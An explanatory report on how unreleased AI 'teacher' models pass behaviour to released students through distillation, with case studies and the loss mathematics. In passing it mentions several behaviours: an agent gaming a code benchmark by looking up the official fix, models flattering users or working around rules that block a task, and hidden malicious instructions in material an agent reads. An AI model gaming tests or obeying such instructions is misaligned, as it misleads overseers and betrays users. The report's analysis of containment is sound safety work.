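# Unreleased teacher models and what reaches the public through distillation

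## Teacher models that stay inside the company, and why that seems safe

Some large AI language models never reach the public, but their developers use them to train smaller models that do. In the best-documented case, on 5 April 2025, Meta published Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also describes a far larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which the company held back because its training had not finished. Meta had already trained Maverick partly to reproduce Behemoth's predictions, and reported that this substantially improved Maverick's quality. Keeping a teacher model like Behemoth in-house looks like a safety measure, whether or not Meta meant it as one, but how much it protects people depends on what the student model learns from it.

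### How the models learn

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on "a" or "located", and almost none on "banana". To produce an answer, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots write everything this way, including computer code and long chains of reasoning.

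Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides training into three stages. Pretraining teaches language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world, mid-training adds a domain such as code or medicine, and post-training brings out particular behaviour such as following instructions. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text (more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because many web pages look like that.

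Developers turn a base model into an assistant mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of example answers written by people or another model. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The scores come from a checker for mathematics, a test suite for code or another model for prose. The two methods can interfere with each other. Meta's engineers found that heavy SFT restricted the model's exploration during RL too much and hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics, so for Maverick they removed more than half of their SFT examples as too easy.

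A teacher can enter at any of these stages. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the idea to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. Training at the time penalized image classifiers equally for every wrong answer, so in Vinyals's example, mistaking a dog for a fox counted as much as mistaking it for a pizza. A trained teacher can also show the student which options resemble each other. If it gives a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car, a student that learns to match those numbers picks up that dogs look rather like cats and hardly at all like cars. Researchers call such a full distribution a soft target, and a single answer ("dog") a hard target. For a language model the options are tokens, and the teacher can supply a new distribution at every position in a text.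 In the broad sense, distillation also includes having the teacher write answers for the student to imitate, or grade the student's own attempts.

Companies distil mainly because large models cost too much to serve. Behemoth, the teacher, uses 288 billion parameters to process each token, while Maverick, the student, uses 17 billion, so the teacher needs very roughly seventeen times the arithmetic for every word a user reads. With distillation, the developer bears the cost of running the teacher during training, and then only the student's lower cost on each of the billions of queries that follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives further reasons in its *Issue Brief* (2026): a small model answers faster, can run on a phone or laptop, and adapts more easily to one job.

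### Four ways for a teacher to be unreleased

A teacher counts as unreleased if the public can neither download nor query it when its student is released. This definition covers several different situations.

Some teacher models are never released, and Meta's Behemoth seems to have become one of them. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Meta had repeatedly postponed its release while engineers struggled to improve it. A company can withhold a teacher because it is disappointing or because it is dangerous, so we can infer little about the reason from the decision alone.

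When Maverick launched, though, its teacher, Behemoth, was still in training. A developer may intend to publish such a teacher later, but the student is released first, after learning from an unfinished model. Safety tests on the finished teacher then come too late to affect the student's release.

Other teachers are open only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the general public. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) notes that the company's staff use the model heavily for coding and "data generation". If that data is used to train other models, Mythos Preview is a teacher, but Anthropic names no released model that learned from it. Restricted access can be brief. On 28 October, Franzen (2026) reported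 in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google was first giving the model to selected cybersecurity defenders. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google has not described Carbon as a teacher, but a teacher on that schedule would count as unreleased if its student shipped in October, and not if the student shipped in mid-November.

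The least visible teachers are internal specialist copies. A developer takes a general model, trains a copy of it intensively in one field, such as mathematics or coding, and then uses the copy to teach the general model what it learned. The specialist isn't intended as a product, so it needs no name, launch or public safety assessment, and outsiders learn that it existed only if the developer mentions it.

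A restricted model and a public one can be the same underlying model under different names, rather than teacher and student. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 this way, so neither had to be distilled from the other.

### The case for keeping the model inside

There is a good argument for keeping a model like Mythos Preview inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Safeguards on a public model have to hold against everyone who tries to get around them, but people without access to a model can't even send it a prompt. Anthropic's risk update leaves dangers from outside use out of its assessment entirely because the model had no general release.

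The case for containment is even stronger for weights, the model's stored parameters. Once a company publishes them, anyone can retrain the model, strip out its tendency to refuse harmful requests and pass on the result, and the company cannot recall the files. Weights on the developer's own servers can still be stolen, but the developer knows where they are, can restrict who has access to them, and can retrain or delete them if something turns out to be wrong.

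A developer can also learn from a model it keeps inside the company. Anthropic ran its usual tests on Mythos Preview and published the results, partly to design safeguards for the models it planned to release. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour, its first such review. Internal use still carries risk because Mythos Preview works as an autonomous agent on real systems. Anthropic rated that risk very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

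*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), written several years earlier, gives the clearest statement of the idea that one might study a powerful model instead of deploying it. It sets out the thinking of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Olah observed that most people in AI safety assumed someone would build agents, systems that act in the world, despite the dangers. He proposed an alternative called "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. For example, instead of using Google Translate to translate sentences, people would have an interface to all the linguistic knowledge in its network. In the comments under the post, which Hubinger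 published as evhub (2019), Olah called the account accurate and credited Nick Cammarata with the name.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a procedure. Developers train the predictive model while using transparency tools to check that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it only models the world and does not search for actions that would achieve some goal. They then use the same tools to extract what the model knows and give that to human decision-makers. Hubinger acknowledged that a model good enough to answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some kind of search, so it may not be possible to separate modelling from optimising in the way the proposal requires. Hubinger also acknowledged that, even if the two can be separated, the tools have to detect optimisation before the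 model becomes able to hide it.

The biggest doubt was whether examining a model's internals could compete with using the model, and Olah thought it probably could not. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, used go as a test. Programs stronger than any human had been freely available for some time, and they had changed how people play. Players learned from them by watching their moves and their estimated chances of winning. Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about go by looking inside the networks.

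This example counts against more than the practicality of microscopes. The go players were in effect students, and the programs' outputs were enough to teach them. Another commenter, Ofer, argued that microscopes are distinctive because people inspect them after training instead of running them for their answers. By that standard, a teacher model is nearly the opposite of a microscope, since its purpose is to produce answers, which the developer collects in enormous quantities.

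### What access controls leave out

The containment argument is entirely about access to the model. Distillation transfers behaviour to a different model without any outsider needing access to the first one. Even if Meta had kept all outsiders away from Behemoth and guarded its weights perfectly, releasing Maverick would still have made public whatever behaviour distillation had passed on to it.

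AI companies know that behaviour passes from one model to another through distillation, and they worry about competitors and criminals using it to copy their models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone who trains on a strong model's outputs may copy its core capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also treats this copying as a safety problem. Outsiders usually have only the text the model returns. A developer distilling its own teacher can also use the full probabilities and the network's internal activations, and can generate as much output as it will pay for. If copying by outsiders is worth defending against, distillation inside the company deserves at least as much attention.

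The comparison is limited because a developer chooses which questions to ask the teacher, can filter the answers, and normally gives the student safety training. A thief has little reason to do any of this. The industry's warnings are therefore decent evidence that one model can gain another's abilities by training on its outputs, but weak evidence that a student made in-house will be as dangerous as its teacher.

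It also matters whether distillation passes on a teacher's capabilities or its dispositions. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as writing a working exploit. A disposition is something it tends to do, such as flattering the user, admitting a mistake, or working around a rule that blocks its task. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its capabilities but judged it the best-aligned model the company had trained, so ideally a student of such a teacher would inherit its dispositions without its hacking skills. The Frontier Model Forum fears the reverse, a copy with the skills but without the restraint. Evidence about one does not settle the other, and the two need different tests. Hard tasks with checkable answers measure a capability fairly directly, but a bad habit may appear only once in ten thousand conversations, and a test of ordinary size can miss it.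 Capabilities can also make bad dispositions more serious. Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview rarely misbehaved, but that its skill made the misbehaviour more worrying when it did.

Distillation almost certainly passes on some of what the teacher has learned, since no company would pay for it otherwise. Holding the teacher back would be pointless only if distillation passed on everything, which is a far stronger claim. Students are usually much smaller than their teachers, which suggests they miss something, but their size doesn't guarantee that they lack any particular skill. Lu points out that small models with stronger training often beat large generalists in the field they trained for. Average benchmark scores don't settle the question either. If a student reaches nine-tenths of its teacher's average score across many benchmarks, containment has worked where it matters if the missing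 tenth includes the ability to break into operating systems, but has failed if the missing tenth is obscure trivia. A disposition can matter more in the student than in the teacher, even if it is much weaker, because the student may have far more users. A student might show some bad habit only a tenth as often as its teacher, but if it has a thousand times as many users, the public will encounter that habit far more often than the teacher's few users did.

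## Which unreleased models are known to have taught released ones

Only the developer knows for certain which models taught a product, so the best evidence is a developer's statement that names both teacher and student. Behemoth is the only strong case by that standard. Other developers describe teachers that have no public names, which makes them harder to trace. The weakest evidence comes from a vague phrase in an Anthropic document and from press reports, one of which Anthropic's chief executive has flatly denied.

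### Behemoth

Meta built all three Llama 4 models as mixtures of experts, in which many layers hold several parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. A model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses for each token. Behemoth has 16 experts and stores nearly 2 trillion parameters, against 400 billion for Maverick and 109 billion for Scout. Behemoth uses seventeen times as many parameters as Maverick for each token but stores only about five times as many.

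Meta pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs and put the "overall data mixture" at more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. It isn't clear which model that figure describes. It directly follows a description of Behemoth's pretraining run, and an independent survey of Meta's public materials attributes it to Behemoth. The survey notes that Meta's model cards give different figures for the released models, about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

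Meta is also unclear about which models Behemoth taught. The announcement's opening summary credits distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both Scout and Maverick. A later technical passage calls Behemoth the perfect choice to teach "the smaller Llama 4 models", but describes codistillation, meaning distillation while teacher and student are both in training, only for Maverick. Scout may have learned from Behemoth in a way Meta didn't describe, or the summary may overstate Behemoth's role.

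Maverick is documented as a student, and Scout may have been one too. The model cards offer weak evidence that only Maverick had a teacher. Scout is the smaller model, yet it took 5 million GPU-hours to pretrain, against 2.38 million for Maverick. A student trained on a teacher's full predictions may need less text, which could explain the gap. But Meta also gave Scout extra training to handle very long inputs, and there may be other reasons for the difference.

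During pretraining, Meta used Behemoth's predictions as targets for most of Maverick's training data, and it ran Behemoth again to make targets for data it added later. At that stage, Maverick probably learned something closer to a base model's knowledge than to a finished assistant's behavior. Meta post-trained Behemoth with a separate recipe, which discarded 95% of the SFT examples, and does not describe Maverick learning from the post-trained version. Other Llama models, which Meta doesn't name, had a smaller role in Maverick's post-training, where Meta used them to identify examples that were too easy to keep.

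Behemoth's later history is known only from press reports. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the launch first to June and then to the autumn or later. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. According to Analytics India Magazine, the Journal's sources also said that Meta's own researchers worried the model would not live up to the company's public statements. The Decoder noted that a Meta spokesperson declined to comment to the Journal.

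According to Analytics India Magazine, the teams working on Behemoth stopped running tests on it that summer, after Meta announced a new superintelligence laboratory, and a release looked unlikely any time soon. According to *Llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's personal website, Meta aborted the model because it performed poorly. That may well be right, though the news reports describe the project as stalled rather than cancelled.

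As far as outsiders can tell, Meta kept Behemoth internal because it disappointed people there, and nobody seems to have thought it too dangerous to release. This limits what we can learn from the case about containment as a safety measure, since Meta was trying to bring Behemoth's abilities to the public through Maverick. The case does show that a model too weak to release can still be useful as a teacher.

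### Google's unnamed teachers

Google's Gemma 3 is a family of small open-weight models. Its post-training relied on distillation from "a large IT teacher", according to Google's technical report, as quoted in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). IT stands for instruction-tuned, meaning that the teacher had already been trained to act as an assistant. It could therefore pass on an assistant's habits, which Behemoth may not have had when it taught Maverick.

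Google has confirmed that it used distillation to train Gemma 3, but its wording doesn't identify the teacher. The teacher could have been one of the large Gemini models that Google already offered to the public when it released Gemma 3, in which case it was not an unreleased model. For Gemma 4, Hugging Face only infers from a similar recipe that some distillation took place, though the inference is reasonable.

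The smaller Gemini models raise the same difficulty. *Gemini 2.5*, a set of third-party notes on Google's report about that series, records that Google used distillation for the models of Flash size and smaller, as it had for Gemini 1.5. To save storage, Google kept only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position instead of its whole distribution. The passage does not name the teacher.

### Specialist copies

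In 2026, most of the teachers that developers described were specialist copies of the model they taught. When a developer trains one model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then on code, then on office work, the skill gained in each stage tends to decay during the next. According to Hugging Face, most leading developers avoid this by training a separate specialist for each field and having them all teach one student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher scores every token. The specialists usually start from the same base model as the student and are no bigger than it, but each is useful as a teacher because it has had more training in its own field.

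*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) clearly describes the procedure. Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned each specialist model in its field, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards chosen for that field. They then distilled more than ten specialists into a single student model. This step entirely replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so much of what V4 gained from reinforcement learning came through the specialists.

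DeepSeek built its system to handle teachers with trillions of parameters each, keeping their weights in central storage and loading them as needed. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on an open model from the chip maker Nvidia, describes the individual teachers in more detail. Nvidia's engineers first trained the general model by reinforcement learning on many fields at once. As they added fields, each one made up a smaller part of every training batch, and the model learned less from each. So they trained more than ten specialists, for work such as software engineering, web search, using a command line and producing office documents. After a first round of distillation, they started new specialists from the improved student, and the old and new specialists together taught the student again. In areas without a specialist, an earlier copy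 of the student was the teacher.

Developers also use distillation deliberately to pass on dispositions, and some of these specialists teach conduct more than skill. Nvidia trained an "agentic safety" teacher to resist malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads while working for a user, such as a résumé or a support ticket. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that an "alignment teacher" had the largest share in the distillation of a later model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, at 30%, ahead of three specialists in images and video with 20% each.

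Teachers can also pass on bad habits by accident, and Nvidia's engineers took precautions against one of them. Their software engineering teacher was trained by fixing bugs in real code repositories, whose later history often contains the official fix. An agent that finds this fix can get full marks without working it out. The engineers deleted the later history from each training copy and blocked the commands and downloads that could restore it. A teacher that had learned to look up the fix would probably have given high scores to a student that did the same.

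The arrangement has spread beyond the biggest companies. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialist teachers, each scoring the student's work in its own field. Hugging Face also lists cases in which the teacher is nearly the same model as the student. GLM-5's developers used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) to restore abilities that later training had weakened. Cursor, which makes coding software, gave its Composer 2.5 model a hint describing the desired behaviour, then trained the same model to behave that way without the hint. This kind of teacher contains nothing dangerous that the student lacks, unless the hint itself is dangerous.

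DeepSeek and Nvidia presumably kept their specialist models internal, since both companies describe them as steps towards a final model. But both publish a good deal, and a specialist could be among the files they have released.

Developers built these specialist models so that the general model could take over their skills, and nobody seems to have withheld them to protect the public. The better the transfer works, the fewer abilities remain exclusive to the specialists. They are therefore the clearest exception to the idea that an unreleased model's abilities stay private. However, they are a poor guide to what happens when a small student learns from a far larger teacher, because here the student has as much capacity as the teacher.

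Nvidia's engineers disclose much more about the outside models that generated Ultra's fine-tuning examples. They name at least six, including two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, which together generated answers to 3.7 million mathematics examples, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which generated 3.5 million worked solutions to programming problems. Anyone can test those models to find out what habits they have.

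Two other contributors are harder to trace. An "internal CUDA agent" supplied examples of repairing and speeding up code for Nvidia's chips. For the office-work teacher, the engineers had "a strong model" complete professional tasks several times each. Their stated aim was to pass its way of working on to Ultra. Their document is otherwise unusually open, but they do not name this model where they describe its part in the training. It may be a public model, but readers cannot look it up.

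### "Other models" in a system card

Anthropic published the system card (safety and evaluation document) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The section on training data lists public web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Those other models were therefore teachers of Opus 5 in the broad sense of distillation. The section doesn't name them or give the amount of data they generated.

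The evidence that a Mythos model taught Opus 5 is weak. Anthropic had a restricted model that was more capable overall, its staff were using the earlier Mythos Preview for "data generation", and Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on some tests. But data generation could mean writing test questions. Successive models from one company share staff, methods and much of their training text, so they would resemble each other even without distillation. And "other models" could equally describe older public Claude models rewriting web pages.

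Opus 5 is also substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic states that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. That gap is consistent with Mythos 5 having no part in the training, but also with Mythos 5 having written much of the data and Anthropic having left out anything to do with hacking. The model underlying Mythos 5 was already available to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. If Mythos 5 did teach Opus 5, people could therefore query the teacher's underlying model before they could query Opus 5.

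Anthropic has not said that Mythos taught Opus 5. Based on the evidence, Opus 5 is a released model whose teachers are unnamed, and any or all of them may be public.

### Rumours and guesses

The best-known rumour concerns Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic never released. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training it and was using it internally to write synthetic data and help score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model already on sale. The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on export controls that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis's account is probably wrong, because Amodei was in a position to know and such a specific denial would be embarrassing if false. His denial covers only 3.5 Sonnet, so it leaves open whether Anthropic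 used 3.5 Opus to train anything else.

OpenAI's case is different because the public could use a version of the reported teacher before the student came out. In August 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a reasoning model code-named Strawberry to produce training data for a coming model called Orion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed a later Verge story about Orion as fake news, but apparently because of the launch date it gave, so his comment doesn't settle the claim about training data. OpenAI released a preview of Strawberry as o1 in September 2024 and released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Even if The Information was right, the teacher would count as unreleased only if OpenAI had used a stronger version of it and kept that version back.

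Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini. Apple might distill Gemini into smaller models that run on its phones, or adapt a copy of Gemini directly. The announcement is consistent with either, so it does not establish that Gemini is a teacher.

Google may likewise have distilled Gemini 4 Neon from Gemini 4 Carbon, though this is a guess. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published on 18 November, presented Neon as a model with frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Google had begun a restricted release of Carbon three weeks earlier, which Franzen reported was meant for gathering feedback and improving guardrails. The timing and lower cost are consistent with distillation, but ordinary engineering also makes models cheaper.

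A model card might show whether Carbon taught Neon, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list with entries up to 5 November 2026, includes Carbon's predecessor Argon and neither Carbon nor Neon. Even if it did, Carbon would not count as an unreleased teacher, because Kavukcuoglu had announced general access to it eight days before Neon's launch.

### The cases side by side

| Teacher | Student | Method | Status of the teacher | Evidence |
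|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Llama 4 Maverick; possibly Scout | Codistillation during pretraining | Still training when the students came out; later stalled | Meta names teacher and student; press reports on the delays |
| "Large IT teacher" | Gemma 3 | Distillation in post-training | Unidentified; may be a public model | Google's technical report, as Hugging Face quotes it |
| More than ten specialists | DeepSeek-V4 | On-policy distillation | Probably internal | *DeepSeek-V4* |
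| More than ten specialists | Nemotron 3 Ultra | On-policy distillation, two rounds | Probably internal | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Four specialists | Nemotron 3.5 Super | On-policy distillation | Probably internal | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Seven specialists | Motif 3 | On-policy distillation | Probably internal | *Motif 3* |
| Unnamed "other models" | Claude Opus 5 | Synthetic data | Unknown | One phrase from Anthropic |
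| Claude 3.5 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Synthetic data and scoring | Never released | SemiAnalysis report; Amodei denied it |
| Strawberry (o1) | Orion (GPT-4.5) | Synthetic data | Preview public before the student | Report in The Information |
| A Gemini model | Apple's foundation models | Not established | Unknown | Joint announcement that leaves the method open |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon | Not established | Public eight days before the student | Guess from timing and price |

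## How a teacher's behaviour is copied into a student

A developer can copy behaviour from a teacher to a student in three main ways. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, imitate its text, or write its own text for the teacher to grade token by token. A teacher can also influence the student less directly, by choosing its training data, judging its answers or setting its tasks. These methods differ a good deal in cost and in how much of the teacher's behaviour the student acquires.

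### Matching probabilities

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divided each logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

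Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T flattens the distribution, so differences among the unlikely options count for more.

Suppose a model could continue "The capital of France is" only with "Paris", "a" or "located". The teacher gives these tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. A half-trained student gives them 2, 2 and 0, so "Paris" and "a" are equally likely.

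| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.468 | 0.422 |
| "a" | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.468 | 0.422 |
| "located" | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.155 |

Training adjusts the student to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far it is from its targets. For distillation, the loss usually has a hard part and a soft part:

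loss = λ · CE(true token, student) + (1 − λ) · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The hard part of the loss is the cross-entropy (CE), minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the true token at T = 1. The soft part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, both at temperature T. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the true token is "Paris", the student's cross-entropy is 0.759 and its divergence from the teacher at T = 2 is 0.120. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.1 × 0.759 + 0.9 × 4 × 0.120, or about 0.51.

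Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy for both the soft part of the loss, which compares the student's predictions with the teacher's, and the hard part, which compares them with the correct labels. They generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the hard part. Using KL divergence for the soft part gives the same training, because it differs from cross-entropy only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot affect.

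The soft part is multiplied by T² because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken it. It pushes each of the student's logits by (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. Raising T increases the divisor and also brings q and p closer together, so the push shrinks roughly as 1/T². In the example, the push on "located", a token to which the teacher gave less than a 2% chance, is 0.131 at T = 2 after multiplying by T², almost three times the 0.047 at T = 1. Soft targets at T = 1 stop pushing "a" towards zero once its probability reaches 0.117, whereas hard targets would keep pushing.

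These small probabilities can carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then used its soft targets to teach a smaller one, after removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after the researchers corrected its overall bias against answering "3". Presumably the teacher had given some images of other digits a small probability of being a 3, and the student learned the shape from those probabilities. Language models are very different from digit classifiers, but the result suggests that developers who delete a subject from a student's training data may not prevent the student from learning it.

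The best temperature depends on the size of the student. A student with 300 or more units in each layer learned about equally well at any temperature above 8, but one with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. A very small student seems to do better when its training ignores the lowest probabilities in the teacher's distribution.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to translation by summing the loss over every position in the sentence. Of the three temperatures they tried, T = 1 worked best. This makes sense because the next word of a sentence is often uncertain and the teacher's probabilities are already spread out. T = 1 also simplifies the loss. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that the student then learns from a single target that blends the true token with the teacher's distribution.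 If the text actually reads "The capital of France is a beautiful city" and λ = 0.5, the blended target is 0.43 for "Paris", 0.56 for "a" and 0.01 for "located".

### How Behemoth taught Maverick

For Maverick, Meta used a variant of this loss that "dynamically weights the soft and hard targets through training". In the formula above, λ would change during training. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the last example would move the target for "Paris" from 0.43 to 0.78, so the student would follow the teacher much more closely and the actual text much less. Meta has not published its formula, its temperature or the direction in which the weights moved. It plausibly changed the weights because Behemoth was still learning too. Behemoth's early predictions were worse than its later ones, so it would make sense to rely more on real text at first.

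Meta says it trained Behemoth and Maverick during the same period to save computation. To produce soft targets, the developer has to run the teacher over the text in a forward pass, which turns input into predictions. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes six. Running Behemoth (288 billion active parameters) just to make targets would therefore have taken between five and six times as much computation as training Maverick (17 billion).

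Behemoth's pretraining already included the forward passes that produce distillation targets, since a model has to predict each token before an algorithm can correct it. Codistillation let Meta use these passes to train Maverick too, so it needed extra ones only for the data it added for Maverick. If Meta collected the targets during Behemoth's training, much of what Maverick learned came from earlier, weaker versions of Behemoth than the one Meta described in April 2025.

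Soft targets also take up a lot of storage. The vocabulary of DeepSeek-V4 has about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, the full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would fill 256 petabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that saves only the teacher's final internal state at each position, which is about 7,000 numbers for a model the size of V4-Pro, and recomputes the distribution when training the student.

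Another option is to keep only the teacher's most probable tokens, as Google did for its smaller Gemini models. This lowers scores on ordinary tests very little. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports no drop on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when a student learned from 15 of roughly 150,000 tokens at each position, though the student matched the teacher's full distribution less closely.

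*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) shows where a student can lose information if it sees only the teacher's most likely tokens. Where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, a student that saw only the top 100 tokens diverged from the teacher about as much as one that saw the whole distribution (0.45 against 0.42). Where the teacher was unsure, the student that saw only the top 100 diverged far more (4.03 against 0.59). Truncation isn't always harmful, and in another experiment a student that saw 1,024 tokens predicted new text slightly better than one that saw them all. Still, a good benchmark score is poor evidence about whether the teacher's weaker tendencies were copied.

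### Imitating text

To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs access to those probabilities and, in the simple form of the method, a teacher and student with the same vocabulary. A developer can train a student to imitate the teacher's text without meeting either requirement.

Kim and Rush started from the idea that a student should match the teacher's probability for every possible complete translation of a sentence. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this directly. Instead they had the teacher search for its most probable translation ŷ of each sentence and trained the student on that, using the ordinary loss for predicting the next token:

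loss = −Σₜ ln q(ŷₜ | source sentence, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁)

On English-to-German translation, students trained on the teacher's translations did better than students trained on its word-by-word probabilities, even though a single translation looks like a crude approximation of the teacher's full distribution. Between English and German, the translation found by the simplest search accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average.

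Developers of chatbots usually sample answers from the teacher instead of searching for the most probable one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, in which engineers took 800,000 samples from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and fine-tuned six smaller models on them for two or three passes. The students belonged to the Qwen and Llama families, which divide text into different tokens from R1's, so R1's probabilities would not have lined up with theirs. Training on text avoids that problem. Generating the text is slow because the teacher produces one token at a time, but R1 generated its answers once and all six students used them.

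A sample contains far less information than a distribution. In the example above, the teacher will write "Paris" about 87 times in 100, and that word doesn't show that "a" was seven times as likely as "located". Lu notes that sampled text is still an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so with enough of it the student is trained toward the same distribution. Rare behaviour can require a lot of samples. A habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 would turn up about 80 times in 800,000 random samples. It would probably not turn up at all if the developer kept only the most probable answer to each question, and a good filter could remove the 80 cases. Developers can therefore inspect generated text much more easily than a table of probabilities.

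The main weakness of imitation is that the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is continuing a text unlike any it was trained on, and further mistakes become more likely. This matters most for long answers. If a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of writing something the teacher would never write, it has only about a 14% chance of writing 2,000 tokens without doing so.

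Lu also reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own sampled answers made it worse at following instructions, which shows that copying can be imperfect even when teacher and student are the same model. Lu suggests this happens because any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on the batch changes the model a little, and from then on the samples come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

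### Grading every token

In on-policy distillation the student does the writing. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed it for exactly the mismatch between training and use that troubles imitation. The student first answers a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer in one forward pass, which gives the probability the teacher would have assigned to each token the student chose. Each token gets a score:

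score = ln p(token) − ln q(token)

As before, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student in the example writes "a", the score is ln 0.117 − ln 0.468, or −1.38. If it writes "Paris", the score is +0.62. Averaged over what the student would write, the score is −0.45. The same number without the minus sign is the reverse KL divergence:

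KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) = 0.45

Soft targets normally use KL(teacher ‖ student), and the order affects what a student can learn. KL(teacher ‖ student) weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for missing anything the teacher does often. The reverse, KL(student ‖ teacher), weights each option by the student's own probability. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse version heavily penalises text the teacher gives a low probability, but does little to penalise a student that never tries something the teacher would do. A skill or habit that never appears in the student's own attempts gets no score, so this method has almost no way to teach it.

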